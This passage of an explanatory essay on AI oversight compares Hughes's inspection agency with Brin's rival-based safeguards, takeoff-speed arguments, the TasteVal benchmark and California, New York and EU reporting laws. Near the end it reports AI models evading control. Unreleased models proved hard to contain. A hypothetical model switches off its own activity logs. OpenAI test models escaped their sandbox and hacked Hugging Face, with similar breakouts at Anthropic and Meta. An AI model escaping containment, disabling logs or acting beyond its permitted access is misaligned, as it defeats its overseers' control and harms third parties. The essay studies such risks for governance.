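Hughes's more hopeful precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which the United Nations set up in 1957. Its inspectors check that countries with nuclear power are not using it as cover for making bombs. Hughes admits that even this progress has been slight, because the agency could ask to see a site, but the UN could not apply enough economic or military pressure to make Iraq, Iran or North Korea cooperate.

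Iraq and North Korea show that good inspection may not be enough. In March 2003 the IAEA reported that it had found no sign of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, but the United States and its allies invaded later that month anyway. In North Korea, inspectors noticed in 1992 that the government's account of its plutonium was inconsistent with their findings. A 1994 deal froze plutonium production for about eight years, but the country tested a bomb in 2006, 14 years after inspectors had noticed the problem. Oversight of AI could fail in a similar way, even in a soft takeoff.

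Powerful states also limit what inspectors may see. In the strategic arms treaties of the early 1990s, neither the United States nor Russia would accept "anytime, anywhere" inspections of nuclear facilities. An AI agency would probably have to negotiate access with the countries where the leading developers are based, which would have the most to hide.

Hughes notes that international enforcement is stronger for copyrights and patents. States must act against domestic firms that violate these rights or face sanctions. He contrasts this with the Genocide Convention, which did not lead the UN to use force against Sudan over Darfur. One likely reason for the difference is that powerful industries wanted their copyrights and patents protected. AI regulation would instead subject some of the most powerful companies to inspection.

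Hughes's best argument against Joy also counts against his own plan. If nations will not give up a useful technology, they may not admit foreign inspectors backed by armies either. *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, dismisses pauses and a worldwide regulator for much the same reason, arguing that no major power will restrain itself while its adversaries press ahead.

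Hughes could answer that countries would give up less under inspection than under a ban, because they would keep the technology. This is reasonable, since governments created the IAEA although they never agreed to abolish nuclear weapons. Still, he concedes that a powerful world agency may sound as quixotic as a ban. The R Street Institute accepts that treaties and sanctions can help against some malicious uses of AI, so governments might reach narrower agreements long before they accept anything like Hughes's agency.

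### Democratic transhumanism and the libertarian objection

Hughes supports regulating technologies for redesigning human beings partly because he wants those technologies. In *Citizen Cyborg*, Hughes (2004) looked for a third way between critics such as Leon Kass and Francis Fukuyama, who opposed such redesign, and enthusiasts who wanted no limits on it. He asked which of these technologies a democratic society should require, allow or forbid.

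In *Democratic Transhumanism 2.0*, Hughes (2002) had already argued that a frightened public will demand bans unless governments can show that new technologies are safe. He also wanted national health insurance to cover enhancements, because voters would resent them if only the rich could buy them. He thought effective regulation would need strong governments, like those of Europe, that could act independently of corporate interests.

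Most transhumanists at that time were libertarians, and many disagreed with Hughes. Ronald Bailey, reviewing the book in Reason under the title "Trans-Human Expressway", found it "remarkably interesting yet wrongheaded". Libertarians object that free competition produces new technology fastest and most safely, and that a global regulator would be little better than a ban. A company that hurts people loses customers and may have to pay damages, so it has a reason to be careful without a government agency telling it to be.

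Hughes replies that this breaks down when the possible damage is too large, because no insurance policy covers the destruction of the biosphere. Imagine a company worth $10 billion whose product has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. A court cannot take more than the company has, so the average losses are:

Society: 1/1,000 × $10 trillion = $10 billion

Company: 1/1,000 × $10 billion = $10 million

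Removing the risk would be worth up to $10 billion, but the company has a financial reason to spend only $10 million. If the accident killed everyone, no court would exist to collect even that amount.

Hughes adds that most innovation in the twentieth century came from large, regulated university, corporate and military laboratories. He reports that Max More, the founder of the Extropy Institute, moved away from libertarianism after considering such catastrophes.

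The insurance argument gives a good reason not to rely on markets alone, but it does not show that governments would do better. The Soviet Union's secret weapons programme was a government project. Citizens might also find it hard to control a world agency with military backing, since they would not elect it directly. Hughes reports complaints that the Codex Alimentarius, the international body for food standards, consults far more corporate spokesmen than public health advocates. His safeguard relies on voters to keep regulators honest, but voters have the least influence at the global level, where he wants the strongest powers.

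### Hughes on AI in 2025 and 2026

A small number of companies deliberately built powerful AI, which Hughes had thought might emerge spontaneously from the internet. His recent proposals are mostly about who should control these companies' models. In IEET's *The Technoprogressive Agenda After Fascism*, written after the November 2024 US election, Hughes called the European Union's AI rules a good start. He also wanted experiments with public ownership of the most powerful models, or with running them as public utilities. Because companies built language models on the work of billions of people, he thinks the public deserves a say in how they operate and a share of the profits.

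Public ownership would make some oversight easier. A government that owned a model could read the test results without a treaty or a warrant, and delay a release without suing a company. But it would be inspecting its own work, and might want the model for its armed forces, so it would still need independent inspectors.

Hughes still wants stronger transnational institutions to deal with AI, biological weapons and nuclear weapons, but this essay gives no details of inspections or sanctions. He also sides with Democrats who think progressives should build more as well as regulate, and he lists AGI among the "moonshot" projects that could speed up innovation. A government that funds a race to AGI may find it hard to stop its own project when an inspector raises a concern.

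According to IEET, Hughes again argued in a spring 2026 talk that AI should be a public utility. He also proposed "universal basic compute" to widen access to AI, and automated tools that citizens could use to watch the powerful.

That May, in the live podcast episode *Live from Cambridge*, Hughes and the philosopher Nir Eisikovits disagreed about which danger was more worrying. Eisikovits worried more that AI would erode what makes people distinctively human, while Hughes took catastrophe seriously even if AI never had consciousness or much agency. In 2007, Hughes had wanted monitors to look for self-willed machines. His newer view gives regulators a more practical task, because inspectors can test what a system does without deciding whether it has a will.

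### Brin and Hughes compared

The two safeguards overlap more than Brin's and Hughes's politics suggest, since Brin's relies on courts and Hughes's relies on whistleblowers. The two men disagree mainly about final authority, which Brin would not give to any single body. Hughes thinks only governments can stop a determined company, and only a global agency can stop a determined government.

Hughes's safeguard, like Brin's, depends on a rough equality of power. In an interview with Roux about democratic transhumanism, Hughes said that democracy requires civil liberties, a relatively equal distribution of wealth and power, and a strong state.

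| | Brin | Hughes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who watches | Rival developers, whistleblowers, citizens and other AIs | National and international inspectors, automated network monitors, unions and civic groups |
| Who enforces | Competitors and customers, with help from the courts | National agencies, and a global body that can call on sanctions or military force |
| What must already exist | Independent rivals of similar strength, access to one another's work, and rules against cheating | Laws, agencies and inspection treaties, supported by open and fairly equal democracies |

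## Whether human overseers could act in time

The rivals Brin relies on need time to find and publish a flaw, and the inspectors Hughes relies on need time to examine a laboratory and obtain an order against it. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky told designers to assume that nobody would have that time.

Yudkowsky contrasted two kinds of caution. Before a company builds a toll bridge, a cautious accountant assumes that half as many drivers as expected will pay. A cautious engineer assumes that ten times as many will cross, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks. For AI, the accountant's caution means assuming a takeoff of months or years, in which the AI needs human help and people can shut it down if the first version goes wrong. The engineer's caution means assuming that superintelligence, or intelligence far beyond any person's, will arrive within "weeks or hours", with no chance to correct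 a serious mistake. Yudkowsky wanted AI designers to think like the engineer. He also believed that a very fast takeoff was the most likely outcome, a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

Assuming that a takeoff will last only hours makes sense when designing an AI, because a design that stays safe through a takeoff that fast would probably stay safe through one lasting ten years. But it is a poor way to choose between safeguards. A government that made this assumption would see no point in hiring inspectors, and if the takeoff then lasted ten years, it would have given up a defence that could have worked.

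### A sudden start after slow research

Yudkowsky (2008), in his chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, explained why a takeoff might be sudden even if the research before it was slow. His comparison was with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 by piling up uranium and graphite. Its behaviour depended on a number called k, the average number of new fissions that each fission caused. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. If it is above 1, the reaction grows until something stops it. A tiny difference is enough, as 10,000 rounds of fission show:

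k = 0.9994: 0.9994^10,000 ≈ 0.0025

k = 1.0006: 1.0006^10,000 ≈ 400

The nuclear reaction just below the threshold has shrunk to a quarter of one percent of its original size, while the one just above it has grown 400-fold. Fermi's team had added material slowly and steadily, so the pace of construction did not indicate how fast the reaction would grow. Yudkowsky thought self-improving AI might have a similar threshold. If each improvement led to slightly less than one further improvement, progress would die out, and if it led to slightly more, progress would accelerate.

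This is only an analogy. Fermi could calculate that k would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers of the pile, but in 2008 nobody could do a similar calculation for AI or show that a single number would determine the outcome.

Yudkowsky also sketched how an AI might turn fast thinking into physical power in about a week. It would work out how to design proteins, order them online from laboratories, and use them to build tiny machines. An AI that thought a million times as fast as a person could do about 19,000 years of thinking in that week. But it would still have to wait for the laboratories and couriers, and a laboratory could refuse the order.

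The same chapter sorts safety plans by how many people have to cooperate. A single group can carry out a local plan, while a majoritarian plan has to win over most people, and a unanimous plan fails if anyone refuses. Yudkowsky thought that raising a hundred million dollars for research was hard, but far easier than changing global politics, which might take decades. He also argued that a majoritarian plan could work only if no single dissenter could cause a global catastrophe. He accepted that laws might help if that condition held, for example by making researchers report their safety strategies. Such laws would not prevent every mistake, but most AIs might turn out safe.

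His argument therefore depends both on politics being slow and on the first AI to cross some threshold being able to decide the outcome for everyone.

Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, doubted that a ban on AGI would work. After the public shock of an "AGI Sputnik", some countries might agree to one, but others would continue development for the economic benefits while diplomats negotiated. A secret AGI project would also be harder to detect from abroad than a nuclear test. A ban before the shock would be difficult because early AGI would look much like ordinary useful software. A workshop of a dozen experts had recently tried to devise tests for progress towards AGI and reached no firm conclusion.

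Goertzel and Pitt thought governments might have time to set up treaties like those on nuclear weapons only if severe technical problems stalled development after the shock. They did not estimate how likely such a stall was. They were arguing against a ban, whereas Hughes wanted inspections, but inspections across borders need a treaty too.

### When people stop slowing the work down

Overseers might misjudge the speed of AI research even if they watched it closely. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that as AI takes over more of the work, the part that still needs people determines how long a project takes. Suppose a project would take people 100 weeks, and machines can do their share in no time at all. If people still do half of the work, the project takes 50 weeks. If they do 1 percent, it takes one week:

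50 weeks ÷ 1 week = 50 times as fast

Sotala and Yampolskiy describe this change as "ninety-nine times faster." They may have been comparing the final speed with that of an all-human project, which would take 100 times as long as the one-week version.

| Share of the work that people do | Length of the project |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 100 weeks |
| 50% | 50 weeks |
| 10% | 10 weeks |
| 1% | 1 week |

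An overseer who tracked only the share of automated work could easily fail to anticipate a large acceleration. An increase from 90 to 99 percent looks minor but makes the project ten times as fast, whereas the much larger increase from zero to 50 percent only doubles its speed.

Machines also take time. If they work ten times as fast as people, the half-automated project takes 55 weeks (50 for the people and 5 for the machines). The project with 1 percent human input takes 10.9 weeks, so the gain is about fivefold, rather than the fiftyfold it would be if machines took no time. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law: speeding up one part of a job helps less and less as the other parts come to take up most of the time. In AI research, one of those other parts is running experiments.

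### How much changes during a delay

The cost of a slow response depends on how much the AI improves in the meantime. If some ability doubles every D months, then during a delay of L months it grows by a factor of:

growth = 2^(L/D)

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) reports a measurement that can supply a value for D. It tests how well AI systems choose experiments and draw conclusions from them, which is part of what scientists call research taste. Separating this from programming skill was difficult, so Jaffe and Sherburn split the work between two AI systems. The system under test, the Researcher, could only describe experiments and study the results. A second system, the Coder, wrote and ran all the code, and was Claude Opus 4.8 in every run.

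The benchmark has eight tasks based on work that AI companies do, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model. Each attempt could take up to 120 hours in total, including up to 40 hours on a single Nvidia H100, an AI chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who had the same Coder and limits but could not use AI to plan experiments or interpret results. At least two experts tried each task, and the best attempt became the standard for comparison.

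The score is the chip time the best expert needs to reach a result, divided by the chip time a model needs. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the model scores 2. Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026, with six runs on each task. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Until December 2025, the leading models' scores doubled every 14 months. Since then, they have doubled about every three months, with an interval from 1.7 to 5.0 months.

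| Length of delay | Doubling every 1.7 months | Every 3 months | Every 5 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two weeks | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Three months | 3.4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| One year | about 130 | 16 | 5.3 |

A two-week delay makes little difference at any of these speeds. After a year, the ability has grown at least fivefold and perhaps a hundredfold, so a slow overseer is also much less certain what it will face.

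The formula can also be used to calculate how long overseers have to respond. If they notice a problem when the system is three doublings away from the point of no return, they have 3 × D. That would be three and a half years at the pace before December 2025, and nine months at the pace since then. But the formula assumes that D stays the same. It would overestimate the time available for the AI that designs its own faster computers, because each doubling takes half as long as the last, and underestimate it if improvements became harder to find.

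### Why efficient research is not power

A score of 16 on this benchmark would mean that an AI could match the best expert's result with a sixteenth of the chip time, not that it was 16 times as powerful. Jaffe and Sherburn also compared the quality of the final results after the full 40 hours, which doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. At that pace, a year's delay would bring a factor of 1.8, compared with 16 at the three-month doubling time. Both figures come from the same models on the same tasks.

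The models also succeeded without new ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI system examine 540 of the models' final submissions and about 1,600 more experiments from the best runs, and it found none with a component that was not already in the research literature. This is weaker evidence of a limit on the models' inventiveness than it seems, because the human experts' submissions contained no inventions either, and forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent much.

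The tasks also come with a clear score, whereas researchers at the frontier often have to work out what counts as progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tried fell by about half. With so few tasks, though, the drop could be due to chance.

The benchmark also doesn't test whether a model can choose a problem worth solving. Kanke (2026) came closer to testing this in *rTaste*, which asked six leading models to propose follow-up experiments to seven recent papers on language processing and rank their proposals. Other AI models judged 194 of the 415 proposals to be sound, valuable and new, but considered only 73 of those both non-obvious and a real step beyond the original paper. The proposals that the models ranked first did better than a random pick, but Kanke could not show that they were better than the ones the models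 had written first.

This kind of judgment is hard to score because experts do not always agree. For a test called TASTE, researchers at Anthropic collected experienced researchers' preferences between 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Although they looked for cases where people agreed, they estimated that human researchers would match the test's answers only 77 percent of the time. Experts can also share a bad habit, so agreeing with them does not guarantee being right. Still, Kanke's result suggests that the ability to decide what to study may be some way behind the ability to run a well-defined study cheaply.

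Power over the world also requires resources such as money, chips, access to computer networks and people willing to follow instructions. An excellent researcher with none of these is not much of a threat, but an AI that broke into a power company's systems could do great harm without any talent for research. TasteVal matters to the argument about speed because better research could make all the other abilities grow faster, and forecasters have begun to include this effect in their models.

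### Takeoff models in 2025 and 2026

Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth (2025), writing for the research organisation Forethought, asked whether AI could drive its own progress through better software alone, with no new chips. Their answer turns on a number they call r, which plays much the same part as k in Fermi's reactor. It is the number of times that software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort behind it doubles. Suppose AI does all the research, so that software twice as efficient does research twice as fast. The time each doubling takes, compared with the one before, is then:

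ratio = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 2, each doubling takes about 71 percent as long as the last, and progress accelerates. If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time. If r is one half, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and progress keeps slowing. Davidson and Eth thought r was probably above 1, but the data were limited.

In a follow-up the same year, Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated how large such an explosion might be. They gave it about a 60 percent chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance of compressing more than ten years into that time. The results depended on their estimates of r, how much AI would speed up research at the start, and how far software could improve before reaching its limits.

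The best-known scenario, *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors, describes a company whose AI can do all its programming by March 2027 and is superintelligent by the end of that year. Overseers would have about nine months to act between those two points. If a legislature began work on a law in March and took a year to pass it, the AI would already be superintelligent.

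Kokotajlo and his colleagues have since replaced the calculations behind the scenario with a computer simulation, the AI Futures Model. Kokotajlo's August 2026 settings give a median date of mid-2030 for superintelligence. The forecast has changed less than the gap between this date and the scenario's suggests, because *AI 2027* described one plausible course of events, while the median is taken from thousands of simulated ones.

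Jaffe and Sherburn put their own measurement into this simulation. In Kokotajlo's settings, research taste doubled about every 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Using TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn measured a doubling every 4.6 points.

| Result of the simulation | Kokotajlo's settings | With the TasteVal figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that better taste alone makes each doubling of research speed come faster than the last | 51% | 88% |
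| Median date for superintelligence | Mid-2030 | Late 2028 |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

Jaffe and Sherburn call these results naive extrapolations. The results depend on three assumptions: that a trend less than a year old continues, that models get better at choosing problems as quickly as they get better at planning experiments, and that what holds for one chip holds for a company with a vast number of chips. The evidence on choosing problems gives some reason to doubt the second assumption. Still, the exercise shows how sensitive the forecast is, since changing one number moved the median by more than a year and a half.

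The economist Tom Cunningham and colleagues (2026) built a more sceptical model. They calculated that each additional point on the same index would have to boost research by 0.154 for progress to sustain itself. Reports of how much AI was helping researchers suggested a boost of only about 0.09. But the model left out research taste, which Jaffe and Sherburn calculate raises the effective supply of chips for experiments by another 0.151 per point. With this added, progress sustains itself across most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues considered plausible.

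That result holds only if AI runs the entire laboratory. If a third of the research budget still goes to people, progress sustains itself only under the more favourable assumptions, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30 percent of spending. This is another form of Sotala and Yampolskiy's point about human input, since the last people in the process make a great difference. It suggests that overseers should watch how much of a company's research still depends on its staff.

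These forecasts mostly have superintelligence arriving months or years after human-level AI. None has it arriving within hours, which Yudkowsky suggested in 2001. If r is above 1, however, the last doublings before software reaches its limits could be very quick, and overseers who had not acted during the slower months would have to respond during those doublings.

### Whether one project could race ahead

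Even a fast takeoff would be easier to oversee if many projects moved together. Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed more about whether that would happen than about speed. In their debate, both accepted that AI could bring enormous growth, but Hanson expected it to spread through the economy and Yudkowsky thought a single project might leave everyone else behind.

Hanson pointed to the history of farming and industry, which both made the economy grow much faster. In both cases, others copied the pioneers, traded with them or hired away the people who knew how it was done. Some countries gained a great deal from being early, but no single farm or factory took over the world. He argued that an AI project would also depend on tools, chips and ideas from outside, so to pull far ahead it would have to improve faster by itself than everybody else put together. He expected AI systems that shared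 standard parts to beat those that tried to do everything alone. He was suspicious of forecasts in which little happens for years and then growth suddenly accelerates, and wanted Yudkowsky to test his theory on familiar cases first.

Yudkowsky replied that an AI able to rewrite its own thinking had no real precedent in farming or industry. He doubted that one AI could easily use parts of another with a different design, so the leader's discoveries might not spread. A small lead could also grow. The delay formula shows how, if L now stands for the number of months by which the leader is ahead. With a three-month lead, the leader's advantage is:

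- 1.2 times, if ability doubles every 14 months
- 2 times, if it doubles every three months
- about 90 times, if it doubles every two weeks

The followers are still three months behind, but a three-month lag now matters much more. Brin's safeguard needs rivals of similar strength, so faster progress would weaken it even if the lag stayed the same. Followers could prevent this by copying the leader, but their success would depend partly on how well the leader kept its secrets.

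Hanson's history is good evidence that useful inventions spread, but widely shared progress can still be too fast for governments to oversee. If the economy doubled every three months, it would grow sixteenfold while a legislature spent a year on a law. Sotala and Yampolskiy report a related argument by the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall, who thought an AGI would do better to specialise and trade than to improve itself alone. But Hall expected AGIs that traded with one another to improve quickly as a community, and that community might leave people behind.

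Gradual progress also carries risks. Sotala and Yampolskiy note that a soft takeoff could produce many competing AGIs, and that the winners might be those least held back by concern for people. Overseers would have more time and more than one chance to correct a mistake, but far more systems to watch.

### Waiting for chips and experiments

An AI that thinks very fast still has to wait for its experiments. If it needs the result of one training run before it can plan the next, a bigger data centre lets it try more ideas at once but does not shorten the wait. This wait is the most practical reason to expect a slower takeoff, and TasteVal includes two tests of how far an AI could avoid it.

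One way is to think harder between experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep working while each experiment ran, until it received the result or had produced a very large amount of text. The model became about 1.4 times as efficient, at 53 percent higher cost, but the estimate was so uncertain that the true effect might be zero.

The other way is to predict an experiment's result instead of running it. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to use earlier runs to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. They compared the models' errors with the error from simply repeating the previous score and with the minimum error possible, since results vary at random. The best models have closed about half of the gap between the two, and if the trend continues, models will close 90 percent of it around October 2030. AI researchers will therefore probably still need to run many experiments for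 the next few years, and these need chips that governments can count and, if necessary, switch off.

Sotala and Yampolskiy cite a suggestion that a shortage of capable researchers holds companies' research back more than a lack of means to run physical experiments. If so, a company that could copy an AI researcher thousands of times would remove the main obstacle to its research.

Bottlenecks give overseers time, and Goertzel and Pitt thought treaties might be quick enough only if there were bottlenecks. But Yudkowsky argued in 2001 that more computing power makes AI easier to build but no easier to build safely. If governments only wait while chips improve, less careful groups will become able to build dangerous systems too.

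### Deciding before the emergency

Overseers can make some decisions before an emergency by agreeing on a trigger, meaning a measurement, a level that counts as dangerous, and the action that follows. When a system reaches that level, someone still has to notice, check the measurement and carry out the action, but overseers have already decided whether to act.

Fermi's reactor had such a trigger. On the morning of the test, before the pile reached its threshold, a radiation detector released an emergency rod that shut the pile down. This was a false alarm, because the team had set the trigger level too low. They adjusted it and resumed that afternoon. Yudkowsky tells the story to show how suddenly a reaction can start, but it also shows that if people decide beforehand what a safeguard should do, it can act faster than they can think.

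Financial markets use the same method. Automated trading contributed to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. A key futures contract stopped falling after the exchange's software automatically paused trading for five seconds, which is too little time for a committee to meet.

Preparation works only if people carry it out. Sotala and Yampolskiy mention Slammer, a computer worm that in January 2003 infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Nobody could have organised a defence in that time, but Microsoft had released a fix six months earlier, and the victims had not installed it.

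The delay formula shows how much a trigger could save. Hughes's unprepared government needed 27 months to pass a law, hire inspectors and obtain an order, while his prepared one needed three. Suppose a third government has a rule that makes a company pause within two weeks of crossing a threshold, and investigates during the pause. If ability doubles every three months, it grows in the meantime by a factor of:

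- 512 for the unprepared government
- 2 for the prepared one
- 1.1 for the one with a trigger

The trend might well not last for 27 months, but the order of the three would be the same at any steady rate of growth. Few governments or companies on record have acted in anything close to two weeks.

A trigger should depend on a measurement rather than a date. A model at a quarter of the experts' efficiency needs two doublings to match them. On the trend before December 2025, that would have taken 28 months, and on the trend since then it takes six. A review scheduled two years ahead would have seemed cautious under the earlier trend but would come 18 months late under the newer one.

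Regulators can enforce a rule only if the measurement behind it is clear enough. A rule might, for example, require a company to pause when its AI matched the best human experts on TasteVal. Claude Fable 5.1 scored about 1.7, but the confidence interval ran from 0.8 to 3.8, so it might be well above the experts or slightly below them. The company's lawyers would certainly point this out. Regulators could set the level lower, but a false alarm would hurt an AI company more than it hurt Fermi, and companies would press for a higher level.

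Triggers avoid some older objections. Goertzel and Pitt said governments could not draw a line between AGI and ordinary software, but a rule based on chip use or test results does not need that distinction. Yudkowsky doubted in 2001 that any law could be clear enough for a court and also guarantee a safe design. He compared such a law to ordering programmers to write well-organised code. Those who did not understand the idea would produce code that only looked organised. A trigger is less demanding because it requires a company to stop and does not certify that the design is safe. Somebody would still have to decide when the company could start again, and that decision could be as slow as any other.

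Jaffe and Sherburn note that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already treat automated AI research as a danger to track in their own safety frameworks. These frameworks could supply triggers for action by overseers, but the companies can rewrite them. Making the triggers binding would require the kind of majority support that Yudkowsky thought took decades to win. Even so, spending a year negotiating them would do less harm before an emergency than during one.

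Triggers that rely on people can also be too slow. If an AI's abilities doubled every day, they would double 14 times during a two-week response, growing by a factor of more than 16,000. At that pace, only an automatic shutdown, or perhaps another AI monitoring it, could respond in time.

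## What outsiders can see, and how quickly they have acted

A trigger tied to a test result helps a government only if someone outside the company learns the result. AI companies hold most of the relevant measurements, and until recently they could decide what to share. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require companies to report some of this information, though often only to a government office.

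### What companies have to report

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Most of its duties apply to companies that earned more than $500 million in the previous year and have used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model, according to the text in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

Each of these companies must publish a safety framework that explains how it tests its models for catastrophic risks and what it does about them. If it makes an important change to the framework, it must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. Until it publishes a change, it must follow the existing framework. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, or at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year.

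The law defines "catastrophic" narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have helped somebody make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or evaded control.

When a company releases a new model, it must publish a summary of these risk tests and their results. If something goes badly wrong, the company has 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. If anyone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to alert a suitable authority.

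New York's RAISE Act uses nearly the same definitions but a shorter deadline. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Companies will have 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) starts the 72 hours once a company has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company can't gain time by delaying its formal conclusion.

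The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI have applied since August 2025, and its AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2026. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, makers of the most advanced models must evaluate them, reduce any risks to society at large, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Companies can meet these duties by following a code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed. Signatories must give the AI Office a detailed report on each of these models before putting it on the European market.

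| | California | New York | European Union |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
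| Internal models | Confidential summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months | The same, but the state has to agree to any other schedule | Unclear for a model that never goes on the market |
| Whistleblowers | Special protection for risk staff | None in the act itself | General EU protection for staff with contracts under EU law |

These deadlines do little to speed up detection, because they are counted from the day the company discovers the problem. If a company takes 60 days to notice that its model has caused a serious incident, California might learn of it after 75 days and New York after 63. New York's stricter deadline saves 12 days, but if the company had noticed the incident in half the time, both states would have learned of it 30 days sooner.

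The laws also help Hughes's officials more than Brin's rivals. California exempts incident reports from public-records requests. From 2027 the state will publish an annual summary, but it will omit company names and anything that would reveal trade secrets. A competitor that wanted to check its own models for a reported fault might have to wait a year for a vague description of it. Rivals can read the published frameworks and test summaries, but companies may redact trade secrets and security details from those too.

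### Internal models

In California, a company must publish test results when it makes a model available to somebody else, so the public gets no report on a model that only the company's own staff use. The company must still send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, though it may choose another reasonable schedule. Someone in the state government may therefore know about a dangerous internal model while the public and rival companies do not.

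At the pace TasteVal recorded, an internal model could also be twice as efficient at planning research by the time the next summary arrives three months later.

The EU's definition of general-purpose AI leaves out models that a company uses only for research or development before it puts them on the market. A company that never sold its strongest model could argue that the rules did not cover that model.

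This gap has become more important. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, November 24) that both companies have internal models far more powerful than any they have released. More than two dozen sources told her that the models had proved difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

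The sources are anonymous and "far more powerful" is imprecise, but some of the evidence is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years. This shows outsiders that the released models are a poor guide to what the companies have, though not how well the unreleased model would do at hacking or AI research.

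Employees were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. This might be safer, because criminals could not rent the models and fewer people could misuse them. But under California's law, the company would never have to publish the models' test results, so the public would learn less about a model held back because it was dangerous than about a safer one that the company sold.

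An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company may slow down or hold back even when that is costly. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Neither reply gives outsiders a way to check. Legislators could fix much of this by requiring a public report once a model passes a certain level of ability, whether or not the company sells it, but they would first have to agree on a clear enough way to measure ability.

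*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a study of SB 53 for the Carnegie Endowment, describes an evidence dilemma for governments. If they regulate too early, they may lock in rules that do not work, and if they wait, serious harm may come first. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for better rules later. Ziosi and colleagues think California will still need fuller incident reports and a plan for AI that fully automates AI research. If AI research were fully automated, the most important evidence would come from internal models, about which the law requires the least disclosure.

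### Who may speak up

When official reports contain little detail, outsiders depend on employees for information. SB 53 gives special protection to "covered" employees, those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, their own manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. If the company punishes one of them and the case reaches court, the employee must first show that the disclosure contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, with clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the disclosure.

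The largest companies must also let covered employees report dangers anonymously inside the company. They must send the employee monthly updates on the investigation and inform directors every quarter.

An engineer who trains models might notice that one of them has been switching off its own activity logs. If she does not work on risk, the special protection does not cover her. California's general whistleblower law still protects her if she reports a suspected crime or breach of the rules to a government agency. But a dangerous model is not always illegal, and she may not know which rule, if any, her employer has broken. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to the AI bill narrowed the group of employees it protects.

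New York dropped the whistleblower section and a requirement for outside audits from its AI safety law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. Employees there have to rely on the state's general labour law. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, but auditors will have to check only whether a company followed its procedures, not whether its models are safe.

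SB 53 does not list journalists among the people a covered employee may tell. But the public learned from people who talked to a reporter how worried many employees were about their companies' internal models. Brin expects whistleblowers to expose secret projects. Some did in this case, but without the protection he considers essential.

### A break-in below the threshold

SB 53 had its first serious test in the summer of 2026. Two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their sandbox, an isolated test environment, and reached the internet. They then hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI's agents had already been carrying out a breakout for months before this.

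California's law did not require OpenAI to report the hack. The state said the incident fell below the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Three of the law's four kinds of critical incident involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour, and only if the deception shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. A developer would probably not have to report a model that broke into a hundred companies and did $50 million of damage but hurt nobody.

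OpenAI revealed the hack itself, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days later. The timing fits Brin's theory, since OpenAI's disclosure may have led its rivals to examine their own tests more closely or made it riskier for them to stay silent. But Anthropic and Meta may already have been investigating.

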